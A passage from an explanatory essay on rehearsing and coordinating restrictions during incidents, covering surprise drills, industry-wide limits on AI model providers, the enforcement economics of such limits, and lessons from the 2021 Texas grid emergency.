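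How people rehearse also matters. In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues published an experiment with airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots handled emergencies well when they were presented as in routine training, but their responses were slower and varied much more when similar emergencies came unexpectedly. A payments company that tests its restriction at ten o'clock on the first Monday of every month may be preparing its staff only for restrictions they expect. After a few announced drills, it would learn more from a surprise one, ideally at the end of a month, when invoices pile up.

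A drill also tests whether people can work under the restriction. If the company blocks payments to new accounts for a day and suppliers hardly notice, managers will be less afraid to block them during an incident. If the treasury department's software breaks at 5 p.m., the company has discovered a dependence it didn't know about during a drill, which it can end by changing one setting.

### Limits that bind everyone at once

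A coordinated limit removes the competitive penalty, because no company falls behind the others. For example, when US exchanges halt trading after a large fall in prices, the halt applies to all of them, so none can take business from the rest by staying open.

For AI, restrictions may be simplest to coordinate through providers. A handful of companies supply the models that thousands of operators use, and a provider that restricts a model restricts it for all the operators it supplies. Operators could still switch to another provider or to a model with public weights. O'Brien and colleagues recognise that a cautious provider may lose out to less cautious ones, and recommend that providers, standard-setters and governments agree on an approach to restrictions in advance and share information about threats.

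An agreement also needs enforcement. In the example with a thousand companies, each gains $4,000 a day by breaking the rule. If inspectors catch one in fifty daily violations, the fine for each one caught has to exceed $200,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If the business at stake were $20,000 a day instead of $6,000, the gain would be $18,000 a day and the fine would have to exceed $900,000. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. They also warn that if only some countries adopt them, the strongest economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. A narrow restriction that sacrifices little value is easier to enforce than a broad one, which is another reason to find out where the harm comes from.

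A complete shutdown of an electricity grid would be a disaster, but operators can coordinate a partial one. In February 2021, a winter storm disabled many power stations in Texas. To keep the whole grid from collapsing, which could have left the state without power for weeks, the grid operator ordered local utilities to disconnect customers, with each utility's share of the cuts based on its size. The grid survived, but the cuts themselves did serious harm. The utilities had planned to rotate them so that nobody would be without power for long, but the shortage was so large that many couldn't, and some homes stayed cold for days. More than 200 people died in the storm.

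The utilities tried to spare hospitals and other critical customers. But some companies that supplied gas to the power stations had never registered as critical, so the utilities cut them off, which reduced the electricity supply further. An AI provider with a list of exempt customers could make the same mistake if it included a hospital but left out the small software company that runs the hospital's fallback.
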